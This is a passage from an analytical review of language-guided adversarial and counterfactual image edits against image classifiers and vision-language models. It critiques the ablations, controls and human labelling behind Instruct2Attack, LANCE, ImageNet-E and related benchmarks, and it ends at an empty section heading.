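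*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) is the closest successor to Instruct2Attack in aim. It generates adversarial images directly from language instructions. One instruction can describe many different pictures, which makes the adversarial search unstable, a problem that starting from a fixed photograph partly hides. To steady the search, the method makes a coarse prediction of where the text-guided denoising is heading. It also uses the hierarchy of class labels to define a successful attack more clearly. With ImageNet's narrow classes, such a hierarchy can distinguish a husky misclassified as a "malamute" from one misclassified as a "toaster", which Instruct2Attack's scoring treats alike.

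## How much of Instruct2Attack's success comes from the words?

Rather little of Instruct2Attack's success comes from the words. Liu and colleagues tested this in their own ablations, experiments that switch off parts of a method to see what each contributes. When InstructPix2Pix carries out "make it in snow" without any search, classifiers lose between 0 and 6 percentage points of accuracy. When the attack also optimises its two arrays, they lose 68 to 75 points. The instruction sets the look of the edited picture, but the arrays cause most of the loss in accuracy.

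### Switching off the arrays

The main ablation uses 500 photographs, the six undefended ImageNet networks and the snow instruction. The array $\alpha$ scales the influence of the photograph, and $\beta$ scales the influence of the instruction. When an array is switched off, all its entries stay at 1. The figures are top-1 accuracies in per cent.

| What the attack optimises | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-B | Swin-L |
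|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit at all | 69.6 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 81.6 | 82.4 |
| Nothing (benign edit) | 64.0 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 82.4 |
| $\beta$ only | 24.8 | 30.4 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 48.0 | 54.2 |
| $\alpha$ only | 19.0 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 |
| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

The benign snow edit lowers accuracy by just under 6 points for the two ResNets and by between 0 and about 3 points for the four newer networks. With only 500 photographs, each accuracy is uncertain by roughly 2 points, so the newer networks' losses could be due to chance. Swin-L's accuracy stayed at 82.4%, but snow may still have affected it by making some pictures newly wrong and others newly right. Still, the benign edit explains at most about 8% of the accuracy lost under the full attack.

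Optimising $\alpha$ alone fools every network more often than optimising $\beta$ alone. This makes the attack's success harder to interpret, because low values of $\alpha$ give the editor the most freedom to redraw the object. When only $\beta$ varies, the guidance at every entry of the latent lies between that for the photograph without the instruction and that for the ordinary snow edit, so the editor has less room to turn a husky into a wolf.

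The $\beta$-only row is therefore probably better evidence of real classifier errors, although nobody checked those pictures either. Swin-L keeps about two thirds of its original accuracy in that row, compared with about a tenth under the full attack.

The same row also shows that the words matter. Without an instruction, $\beta$ would have nothing to scale. The instruction supplies a direction in which the image can change, and the search determines where and how far to follow it.

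### One sentence works about as well as another

If the meaning of the instruction mattered much, some instructions should work far better than others. Liu and colleagues report classifier accuracy under each instruction for 22 combinations of network and defence: six undefended networks, ten adversarially trained ones and six protected by purification. The table averages these accuracies.

| Instruction | Undefended | Adversarially trained | All 22 |
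|---|---|---|---|
| "make it in snow" | 7.2 | 3.8 | 17.64 |
| "make it at night" | 7.8 | 3.1 | 17.45 |
| "make it a sketch painting" | 4.3 | 2.3 | 16.40 |
| "make it a vintage photo" | 4.4 | 2.2 | 15.41 |
| Written by GPT-4 for each photograph | 8.5 | 4.5 | 17.59 |

Across all 22 combinations, the averages differ by just over 2 points, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack is not sensitive to the instruction. The difference is larger on undefended networks, where the GPT-4 instructions leave twice as many correct answers as the sketch instruction. But these networks start at about 80% accuracy, and even the weakest set of instructions removes 89% of that, while the strongest removes 95%.

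The tailored instructions, which took the most effort to produce, are the least effective in both of the first two columns. This is probably because turning an image into a sketch or a vintage photo changes the whole picture, while "Add bamboo in background" changes only part of it and so limits the effect of adjusting $\beta$, though nobody has tested this explanation. All five instructions describe a visible change, so none of them shows how well the search would work with an instruction that describes no change.

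### A noise attack with the same limit

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, introduced an attack that uses no language and no image editor. Their Lagrangian Perceptual Attack adds noise directly to the pixels, but it limits the noise by LPIPS distance, where most noise attacks limit the change to each pixel. It looks for the picture $\tilde{x}$ that maximises

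$$\max_{i\neq y}\big(z_i(\tilde{x})-z_y(\tilde{x})\big)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde{x},x)-\epsilon\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class, $d$ is the LPIPS distance and $\epsilon$ is its limit. The first part becomes positive as soon as any wrong class outscores the right one. The second part is a penalty for exceeding the limit.

The attack starts from the photograph with a little random noise added. At each step, it computes which change to the pixels would raise the objective fastest, estimates how quickly the LPIPS distance grows in that direction, and uses that estimate to set the length of the step. The steps shrink to a tenth of their initial size over a run. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.01, and if a run ends outside the limit, the attack multiplies $\lambda$ by ten for the next run. After five runs, it projects any picture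 still outside the limit back inside it.

Instruct2Attack uses the same kind of penalty, and Soheil Feizi is a co-author of both papers. Liu and colleagues describe their method as a special case of this family of attacks. They fixed $\lambda$ at 100 because the search left 28.8% of the pictures over the limit at 10 and none at 100. The main difference is that the noise attack can set each of the 196,608 pixel values directly, whereas Instruct2Attack sets 8,192 array entries that affect the picture only through the editor.

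Liu and colleagues ran the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack with the same LPIPS limit of 0.3 that they used for Instruct2Attack. It reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.04% on the six undefended networks and to between 0% and 2.26% on the ten adversarially trained ones, beating Instruct2Attack on all 16.

For the adversarially trained Swin-L, three results now stand side by side:

| Attack | What it changes | Limit | Accuracy left |
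|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Pixel noise | 4/255 per colour value | 59.56% |
| Lagrangian Perceptual Attack | Pixel noise | LPIPS 0.3 | 1.40% |
| Instruct2Attack | The scene, by instruction | LPIPS 0.3 | 4.98% |

The paper's headline result compares the first row with the last. The middle row keeps the noise and changes only the limit, and accuracy falls even further than under Instruct2Attack. The looser limit is therefore enough to explain the drop from 59.56%, so the headline result is not evidence that language finds weaknesses that noise would miss.

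Noise at an LPIPS distance of 0.3 is probably hard to notice at a glance, so the comparison doesn't seem unfairly favorable to the noise attack. Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers a photograph and its attacked version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. The workers answered "different" for 14% of pairs from the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack at a limit of 0.25 and 27% at 0.5, compared with 11% of pairs with noise limited to 4/255 and 4.1% of identical pairs.

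So noise at 0.3 is probably only a little easier to notice than noise at 4/255. Liu and colleagues' benign edits have about the same average LPIPS distance, yet nearly everyone would notice that a lawn had turned white, so an equal LPIPS limit does not make a scene edit as inconspicuous as noise. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the workers' answers across attacks, but those attacks were all noise, slight warping, compression patterns or colour shifts.

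So a white-box attacker who only wants a wrong answer gains nothing from the instruction against adversarially trained classifiers either. Instruct2Attack does better on classifiers that the attacker can't see. Adversarially trained models that weren't used in the search averaged 39.90% accuracy on its images, compared with 54.81% on the noise attack's. Instruct2Attack also has a large advantage against purification.

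### Less room for snow

Liu and colleagues also varied the LPIPS limit, using the undefended ResNet-18 and the snow instruction. They report accuracy and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of a set of generated pictures differ from those of real ones.

| LPIPS limit | Accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 34.71 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 44.03 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 56.72 |
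| 0.5 | 0.2 | 73.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 80.83 |
| 1.0 (in effect no limit) | 0.2 | 82.28 |

In the first row, the limit of 0.1 is about a third of the distance that an ordinary edit covers, so most pictures have room for only a fraction of the usual snow. Yet the attack still lowers accuracy from 69.6% to 15.6%, which is four fifths of the total loss at a limit of 0.3. The ordinary edit covers roughly three times the distance but lowers accuracy only to 64.0%. This suggests that the snow itself is not the main reason the classifier fails.

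At the other end, looser limits make the pictures worse. Liu and colleagues warn that a high limit can make the edit itself fail, so that the output no longer shows what the instruction asked for. They chose 0.3 as a compromise between picture quality and attack strength. (Their text describes FID as falling when the limit rises, but the figures go up, which fits their conclusion that quality gets worse.)

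We also can't tell how much of the rise in FID comes from snow and how much from damage, because even flawless snowy pictures would differ from ordinary photographs, and the paper gives no FID for the benign edits. And because FID describes a whole set of pictures, it can't show whether a particular dog is still the same breed.

### Are the edited pictures natural images?

Liu and colleagues interpret their results differently. They say the attacked pictures lie on the natural image manifold, and they attribute the failures to combinations that are rare in the training data. These claims are linked because misclassifying a natural picture is an ordinary mistake that a classifier makes on new data.

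That link rests on Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They worked with small images of letters, digits, clothes and faces. For one dataset, they generated the letters from known fonts and transformations, so they knew which images belonged to the manifold. Ordinary adversarial noise left the manifold almost at a right angle. When they confined the search to the manifold, they still found images that fooled the classifier, with meaningful changes such as an "8" without its tail. They found that resisting attacks confined to the manifold is essentially the same as generalising well to new data.

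However, their definition also has two conditions. An image counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier mislabels it and its original label is still the most probable one. Stutz and colleagues warn that without the second condition, the search can turn a "5" into a real "6". To prevent this, they trained a separate generator for each class on most of their datasets, so that the generator for "5" could draw only fives. Instruct2Attack lacks this safeguard because it uses a single editor that can draw any class. Even if all its pictures were natural, some could still show a different animal from the original.

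The best evidence for Liu and colleagues' view is transfer, meaning that images made to fool one classifier also fool others. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) discusses unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong, such as a shark lying on sand. Different classifiers tend to fail on the same photographs, probably because they have learned the same shortcut, in this case associating sharks with water. If Instruct2Attack's images exposed such shortcuts, they should also fool many classifiers. They do transfer better between adversarially trained models than images from the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack or StAdv's warped images.

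But attacks that have no editing instruction transfer well too. Collins and colleagues ran several attacks against ResNet-50 and tested the resulting pictures on Swin-B. Swin-B misclassified 4.5% of the clean pictures, 5.5% of those with ordinary pixel noise from PGD, and 42.4% of those from DiffAttack, which changes a photograph's latent directly while keeping the result close to the original. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises the latent of a pretrained image autoencoder, without running the denoising process, and also finds strong transfer. It attributes this to the decoder, which confines the changes to smooth, spatially coherent patterns. Instruct2Attack's pictures pass through a decoder of the same general kind, so the decoder could also explain their transfer, whatever the instruction.

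Using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee natural pictures either. According to Collins and colleagues, steering the denoising with an ordinary classifier's gradient often gives almost the same picture that the model would have made anyway, plus a faint adversarial pattern. They suspect that the result is a compromise between two forces. The diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural images, and the gradient pushes it towards the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, which is usually only a tiny change away. Instruct2Attack uses the gradient to adjust its arrays rather than inserting it into each denoising step, but it is subject to the same two forces. The strong results at an LPIPS limit of 0.1 fit this account.

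Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) ran a more direct test in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*. They passed clean and attacked images through a diffusion model, turning each image into noise and then denoising it, and trained a detector to tell the results apart. For DiffAttack, the detector was right 99.9% of the time. They conclude that attacked images lie off the manifold that the diffusion model has learned. But the detector may have learned to spot traces of the decoder that DiffAttack's images had passed through, or the black borders that the researchers had added to reach the required size. The study also didn't include Instruct2Attack. A fair test would compare attacked edits with benign edits from the same editor.

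The benign edits are also the main problem with attributing the attack's success to rare training data. A husky in plain snow is as rare in the training photographs as a husky in optimised snow. Rarity may explain the 5 or 6 points that the ResNets lose to plain snow, but it can't by itself explain the further 60 or 70 they lose when the snow is optimised.

Liu and colleagues could reply that "a husky in snow" describes a vast number of possible pictures, and that the search finds the few that the classifier gets wrong. This is coherent, and the ablations don't rule it out, but the attack would then lose most of its diagnostic value. An engineer who learns that a classifier fails in snow can collect snowy photographs, whereas learning that it fails on particular arrangements found by a gradient search adds little to what noise attacks already show.

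### The missing controls

Three further experiments would help to settle how much the words contribute. Liu and colleagues' paper and its supplement contain none of them.

One test is to run the attack with an empty instruction. $\beta$ would then have no effect, so the search could use only $\alpha$. With the snow instruction at full strength, optimising $\alpha$ alone leaves ResNet-18 at 19.0% and Swin-L at 36.0%. If the figures were similar without any instruction, the snow instruction would be adding almost nothing to that part of the attack. An instruction such as "leave the picture as it is" would complete the test, because it gives $\beta$ text to act on without asking for a change.

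Another control is a set of random arrays. The existing ablation compares optimised arrays with arrays full of ones. The optimised arrays weaken the guidance, and they do so at places chosen to make the classifier fail. Shuffling the entries of an optimised array would keep the amount of weakening but randomise the places. If accuracy then recovered, the attack's success would depend on details fitted to that one classifier. If accuracy stayed low, the weakened guidance would itself be spoiling the pictures, and the search would explain less of the attack's success.

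Human labelling is the most important omission, and it needn't cost much. *SCOOTER* collected 50 annotations for each of three diffusion-based attacks and paid participants £9 an hour for sessions of about 18 minutes. For Instruct2Attack, people could label the benign edit, the $\beta$-only version and the fully attacked version of the same photograph, or choose no class. If they still saw a husky in the first two but often not in the third, much of the extra damage from $\alpha$ would come from redrawing the dog.

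## What do plain-language edits do when nothing is optimised against the classifier?

Benign edits lower image classifiers' accuracy by a few points. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) measured drops of 4 to 8 points on ImageNet photographs, close to the 0 to 6 points that plain snow caused in Liu and colleagues' ablation. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they showed some of the edited pictures to people, who judged that about one in twenty no longer matched its original label. That share is large enough to account for much of the drop.

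### How LANCE edits a photograph

LANCE, short for "language-guided counterfactual images", writes a caption for a photograph, changes one thing in the caption and edits the photograph to match. The result is a counterfactual image, which shows the same scene with one thing changed, such as a dog sled with a different breed of dog in front of it.

BLIP-2, the captioning model that Instruct2Attack also uses, writes a caption of at least 20 words. A language model then rewrites it. To train this model, Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 produce about 600 caption edits and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open language model, on them. The result changes one of five things. For the caption "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table", it proposed edits like these:

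| What changes | Proposed edit |
|---|---|
| Subject | The hockey puck becomes a basketball |
| Object | The wooden table becomes a marble table |
| Adjective | The hockey puck becomes rustic |
| Image domain | The photograph becomes a painting |
| Background | The scene moves to a busy hockey arena |

"Hockey puck" is one of the ImageNet classes in the test, so the first edit would make the label false. To catch such cases, LANCE uses a model to measure how similar each edit is in meaning to the class name, and discards edits that are too similar. When the researchers checked 500 caption edits by hand, the filter's decisions matched theirs almost every time. Most of the edits it missed affected the labelled object indirectly. For example, it allowed an edit that turned a typewriter into a painting in a photograph labelled "space bar", which would probably remove the space bar.

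Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph, using null-text inversion and Prompt-to-Prompt. The result depends heavily on the share of denoising steps in which the editor copies the original's self-attention maps, which record how the parts of a picture relate to each other. Changing the background requires less copying than changing a colour. LANCE tries six values for this share, between 40% and 90%, and checks the results with CLIP.

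The main check is the one that Brooks and colleagues used to filter their training pairs. With $E_I$ and $E_T$ for CLIP's image and text encoders, $x$ and $c$ for the original picture and caption, and $x'$ and $c'$ for the edited ones, it computes

$$\frac{\big(E_I(x')-E_I(x)\big)\cdot\big(E_T(c')-E_T(c)\big)}{\big|E_I(x')-E_I(x)\big|\,\big|E_T(c')-E_T(c)\big|}.$$

A high value means the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. (The paper's printed formula subtracts this value from 1, which would favour pictures that changed in the wrong direction, so the subtraction is probably a mistake.) The edited picture must also match the new caption better than the old one. Neither check directly tests whether the labelled object is still in the picture.

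LANCE's algorithm lists the classifier as an input but never uses its predictions to choose or adjust an edit, so every classifier is tested on the same images.

### Accuracy before and after the edits

The test used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes, such as "dog sled", "howler monkey" and "seat belt", that classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings. These classes should be more sensitive to edits than most, so the drops are probably larger than the same edits would cause across all 1,000 classes. LANCE produced 781 edited pictures from 750 validation photographs, 50 per class.

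The comparison includes two controls. One inverts and reconstructs each photograph without changing the caption. The other uses a fill-in-the-blank language model to replace a random word in the caption. The figures are top-1 accuracies in per cent.

| Classifier | Unedited | Reconstructed | Random word changed | LANCE | Drop under LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 78.81 | 74.01 | 5.8 |
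| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 81.91 | 79.00 | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 85.79 | 81.18 | 4.2 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 50.13 | 48.27 | 8.0 |

Reconstruction changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the loss doesn't come from the encoder, the decoder or the inversion. Random word changes hurt accuracy less than LANCE's edits on all four models, and ConvNeXt's accuracy rose slightly. For CLIP, however, the drop was about three quarters as large as with LANCE's edits, so choosing carefully what to change added little there.

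With fewer than 800 pictures on each side, each drop has a standard error of about 2 points. All four drops are probably real, but the differences between the models could be due to chance. CLIP's result needs extra caution because CLIP also helped to select the pictures. Keeping only edits that CLIP scores as a clear change could favour pictures on which its predictions change.

The mix of classes also differs between the two sets. The unedited set has 50 photographs of each class, but LANCE produced many more edited pictures for some classes, such as "swimming cap", than for others, such as "hockey puck". "Swimming cap" was also among the hardest classes after editing. Some of the measured drop in accuracy could therefore come from counting a difficult class more often, and comparing each class separately would remove this effect.

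### Dog sleds and howler monkeys

The individual failures are more informative than the averages. ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of huskies pulling a dog sled, but no longer did so after LANCE changed the huskies to schnauzers. Its confidence also fell for other breeds, including some that commonly pull sleds. Prabhu and colleagues suspect that few training photographs showed schnauzers with sleds.

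Semantic attacks ideally make this kind of edit. The label refers to the sled and the edit changes the dogs, so a person would have no doubt that a sled pulled by schnauzers is still a dog sled.

To find patterns across a class, LANCE groups similar caption edits and ranks the groups by how much they change the classifier's confidence in the original label. ResNet-50 was sensitive to background colour for howler monkeys, vehicle type for seat belts, and the change from photograph to painting for sunglasses. The howler-monkey result agrees with Hard ImageNet's earlier finding about colour cues in the surroundings. The dog-breed result is new, and the paper doesn't test it on real photographs of other breeds pulling sleds.

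Edits that change the image domain are harder to interpret. After one edit turned a howler monkey into a sculpture, ResNet-50 classified the image as "chimpanzee". That is a mistake if a sculpture of a howler monkey still counts as a howler monkey, which ImageNet's labels don't make clear. Turning photographs into paintings lowered ResNet-50's accuracy in every class except "baseball player".

Across the five types of edit, changes to the background had the largest effect, followed by changes of image domain. The measure behind this ranking is the average of

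$$\big|\,p_y(x)-p_y(x')\,\big|,$$

where $p_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the original label. Because it ignores the sign, it counts an edit that makes the classifier more confident in the right answer as much as one that makes it less confident. It measures sensitivity, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for each type of edit.

### How much of the drop could lost labels explain?

Fifteen people from outside the research team judged a random sample of 50 edited pictures, ten for each type of edit. They gave the pictures an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for how well the edit matched the new caption. In 95% of cases, they said the original label was still plausible.

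The remaining 5% may matter more than it seems. Suppose that 5% of all 781 edited pictures had lost their label and that every one of them counted as an error. Before the edit, ResNet-50 would have been right on about 80% of them. The lost labels would then cost

$$0.05\times 79.86\approx 4.0\ \text{points},$$

out of a drop of 5.8. For ConvNeXt, the same calculation gives 4.3 points, slightly more than its whole drop of 4.2. ViT-B could owe 4.3 of its 6.4 points to lost labels, and CLIP 2.8 of its 8.0.

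Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that such pictures can distort the measured drop, but say they are too rare to matter much. An error rate of 5% is low, but it is not small compared with a drop of only 4 to 8 points.

The top-5 results suggest that the worst case is too pessimistic. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the label is among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes. A picture that no longer contains the object should often fail this easier test too. If all of the 5% had failed it, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy would have fallen by 4.8 points, but it fell by 2.9, and the other three models also lost less than this calculation predicts. Either fewer than 5% of the pictures had lost their object completely, or the classifiers could still predict the class from the surroundings. The second explanation is quite plausible because researchers chose these classes for having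 surroundings that help identify them.

The 5% figure is uncertain. It corresponds to two or three pictures in a sample of 50, and the paper reports a spread of 4 points around the average. Lost labels could explain ResNet-50's entire drop if the rate is 9%, but less than a point of it if the rate is 1%.

The question was also lenient, because the raters saw the original label and judged whether it was plausible instead of naming the object unprompted. However, they didn't judge the unedited photographs. Some ImageNet labels are wrong, so people might have rejected the labels on a few of these pictures even before the edit.

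Background and domain edits changed the classifiers' confidence most and had the lowest label consistency, at 93% each. Adjective edits had the highest, at 99%. With ten pictures per edit type, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they fit the raters' other scores. Background edits scored lowest for matching the caption, partly because the editor sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture.

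An edit can also change the labelled object as a side effect. In one photograph labelled "miniskirt", changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in the caption led the editor to change her clothes as well as her age. In another, a typewriter became a stapler and the space bar disappeared. A filter that only protects the class word would allow both captions.

### Edits that keep the animal's own pixels

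One way to avoid lost labels is to stop the editor from redrawing the object. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with masks that mark the animal's pixels in each photograph. Its editor takes numerical settings rather than text, but the results are a useful comparison for LANCE.

At each denoising step, the program generates a new background and then puts the animal back:

$$x_{t-1}=M\odot x^{o}_{t-1}+(1-M)\odot x^{b}_{t-1}.$$

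Here $M$ is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere, $x^{o}$ is the original animal with that step's level of noise, and $x^{b}$ is the new background. The finished picture therefore contains the animal from the photograph. To change the background's complexity, the program steers the denoising towards more or less fine detail. It can also shrink, move or rotate the animal before blending it in.

Li and colleagues applied 11 such changes to 4,352 photographs from 373 animal classes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three classifiers lost, from initial accuracies of 92.69%, 95.96% and 96.42%.

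| Change | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added and removed, nothing else changed | 1.97 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Simpler background | 7.30 | 4.46 | 3.75 |
| More complex background | 13.35 | 6.23 | 4.86 |
| Background steered by an adversarial signal | 29.92 | 21.44 | 16.49 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.26 | 12.34 | 9.47 |
| Shrunken animal at a random position | 26.46 | 15.38 | 12.40 |

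Even a simpler background lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points, and a more complex one lowered it by 5 to 13. The complex backgrounds reduced accuracy more for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B than LANCE's edits did for the same kinds of network, although the animal stayed the same. These losses are therefore better evidence than LANCE's that changes to the surroundings cause real errors. They don't show that text-guided edits in particular cause them. A complex background might also still hide an animal's outline or add a second object.

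Only the row with the adversarial signal isn't benign. The signal roughly doubled ResNet-50's loss and more than tripled the loss of the other two classifiers. But ResNet-50 still classified about 63% of the pictures correctly, compared with 2% under Instruct2Attack. Instruct2Attack probably lowers accuracy more because it can redraw the object and optimises each picture against the classifier under test, while ImageNet-E uses the same fixed set of pictures for all classifiers.

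Adversarially trained classifiers did worse than undefended ones in the Instruct2Attack results, and ImageNet-E shows that some of this weakness appears without any search for edits that fool the classifier, at least for changes of size. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 25.51 points when animals were shrunk, compared with 21.26 for an ordinary ResNet-50. With more complex backgrounds it lost 13.62 points, about the same as the ordinary one.

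After finding with the benchmark that ResNet-50 was sensitive to backgrounds, Li and colleagues randomly swapped the backgrounds of the 8,781 training photographs that had masks during training. The model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 77.48% to 79.00%.

### Other ways to choose what to change

LANCE takes its ideas for edits from captions. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead has the user write a list of attributes. The program uses CLIP to turn each attribute into a direction in the latent space of StyleGAN, an older type of image generator. It then searches for the combination of attributes that makes the classifier fail, and reports how sensitive the classifier is to each. The attributes are readable, but the search makes this an attack rather than a benign test. The program also can't find a weakness involving an attribute the user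 didn't list, such as the breed of a sled dog.

A second alternative is to generate new pictures from scratch, as *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) does using text variations that people wrote, such as adding snow. Pictures from a text-to-image model differ from ImageNet's even without the snow, so a classifier's errors on them may have nothing to do with it. The method therefore uses ImageNet's photographs to learn a new text embedding for each class, which works in a prompt like a word meaning "husky as ImageNet shows it".

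Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used this technique in *CNS-Bench* and measured its benefit. ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from ordinary class names and 74% of those it generated from the learned words. They then trained small add-ons to the image model that work like sliders, so one picture can go from light to heavy snow. Their benchmark has 14 kinds of change and more than 192,000 pictures.

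The sliders show where a classifier starts to fail. Errors increased gradually with snow but appeared suddenly at a certain strength of the cartoon style. One possible reason is that ImageNet has a "comic book" class, which may well be a fair label for a cartoon of a dog.

Dünkel and colleagues also compared two automatic filters for removing pictures that no longer show their class, using generated pictures they had labelled by hand. The first used only CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its text. It removed 90% of the bad pictures but also 36% of the good ones. Many of these good pictures were hard to classify, so removing them made the classifier's drop in accuracy look smaller than it was. The second filter also compared each picture with its unchanged version, using CLIP and another image model, DINOv2. It removed 88% of the bad pictures and only 12% of the good ones. In a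 user study, about 1% of the remaining pictures didn't show their class.

LANCE's CLIP check compares changes rather than single pictures, but it may also discard some hard, valid edits. That would understate the classifiers' weakness, while edits that no longer match their original labels would overstate it. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without labels for both the accepted and rejected pictures.

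A stress test is most useful if it predicts what happens on real photographs, and the best evidence that edited pictures can do this comes from medicine. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) generated chest X-rays and mammograms as they might have looked from a different scanner or for a patient of the other recorded sex. The losses on these pictures tracked the losses on real data from other sources much better than tests that only changed brightness or contrast. Their generator doesn't use text instructions, and it largely preserves each patient's anatomy. The result supports testing with edited pictures in general, but it doesn't show that Stable Diffusion's pictures of schnauzers predict what happens on real photographs.

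### Tests with current editors

LANCE used a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. Newer editors follow instructions much better, which should reduce accidental changes. The most detailed tests with these editors examine vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, rather than classifiers with a fixed list of classes.

In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such models on scenes a robot might encounter. They used Gemini 3 Pro Image and Qwen-Image-Edit to make 2,596 of the benchmark's 7,183 examples. The edits add difficulties that occur in real rooms, such as glare, shadow, clutter or a busy pattern on the table. Each instruction also specifies what must stay the same. For example, one instruction is to create a bright, overexposed area on the foreground surface while preserving the scene's structure as far as possible.

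People then checked that every edited picture showed the intended difficulty, that the question still made sense and that the recorded answer was right, and they corrected questions or answers where necessary. This is a much stronger safeguard than LANCE's automatic filters and its sample of 50. The table gives percentage accuracy on the same scenes and questions before and after editing, averaged within each model family.

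| | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.6 | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 51.0 | 53.5 | 64.3 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| After editing | 35.5 | 36.8 | 40.1 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Drop in points | 15.5 | 16.8 | 24.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The three Qwen families lost 15 to 24 points of accuracy, far more than LANCE's classifiers did. The other two started with such low accuracy that their small drops don't show robustness.

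Wu and colleagues chose edits that hide or weaken the evidence for the answer, whereas changing the breed of a sled dog leaves the sled in full view, so the larger drops don't mean that newer editors expose more mistakes. An edit can leave the answer correct but make it hard for people to find. Many of the benchmark's tasks also require the model to mark an object's position, and part of the scoring for boxes requires a 95% overlap with the correct box. If the paired scenes are scored the same way, a model could recognise the object and still fail because its box was slightly off.

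The comparison also lacks a control in which the editor redraws each scene without adding a difficulty. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes such a control. Gemini changes an attribute that determines the answer, and it also regenerates the original pictures with their content intact. Both sets carry the same traces of the image model, so those traces can't explain a difference in accuracy. LANCE's reconstructed photographs serve the same purpose.

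Qwen-Image-Edit can also undo some of the damage. Wu and colleagues had a small Qwen model identify the difficulty in each picture and had the editor reduce it. The question was then answered using both the original and the repaired picture. Accuracy on the benchmark rose from 43.2% to 49.0%, though in some cases the repair changed an important detail and made a correct answer wrong.

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite failure, in which a model keeps its old answer after the picture has changed. Their program asks a vision-language model a question and has it explain its answer. An editor then changes something the explanation mentions, and the program asks again. One model identified a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned the strings.

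Across 300 pictures with questions, six models gave answers that fitted the first edited picture in 58% to 71% of cases. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60 out of 1 when the explanation also had to fit and further edits were included. A model can sometimes pass without changing its answer. For example, if it recognises a car by its headlights and tyres, it can still use the tyres after the headlights are removed.

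Since a failed edit would make a correct model look wrong, each picture has to pass an automatic check. At least 10% of the pixels in the target area must change, and less than 30% of those outside it may change. The check only measures where the picture changed, so it would accept a racket with new strings in place of the old ones. On 128 edits, however, its results matched one human judge's in 90% of cases and another's in 95%, while the two judges agreed with each other in 87%.

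The choice of editor hardly affected the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.61 on pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image and 0.60 on pictures from FLUX.2 Max. Replacing the language model that selected the features and judged the answers had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.53 and 0.54.

*SafetyPairs* (2025), which uses FLUX.1 Kontext, checks the content of each edit more directly. A language model writes roughly five yes-or-no questions per edit, some about what should have changed and others about what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited picture, which is kept only if every answer is right. For LANCE's typewriter, the question "Is there a space bar?" would probably have caught the stapler. Newer editors still need such checks. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), some FLUX night edits of driving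 scenes came out almost completely black.

Language models can also plan the tests. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that studies what an image classifier relies on. It finds the ImageNet pictures with the highest scores, writes instructions that change one aspect, such as an object's colour, and compares the scores before and after the edit. Each of these edits is benign by itself, but an agent that uses the scores to choose its next instruction, and keeps the instructions that lower the scores most, is running an attack.

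## Can an attack search over the words themselves?

An attack can search over the words themselves if the attacker can generate many pictures. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a genetic algorithm to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, repeatedly recombining the prompts that had worked best so far. A classifier got 84.7% of the resulting animal pictures wrong, compared with 36.5% for random words from the same lists and 4.1% for plain prompts such as "generate an image of dog". The method makes new pictures rather than editing a given photograph, so it doesn't yet show that editing instructions can fool a classifier.

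### Why words are hard to optimise

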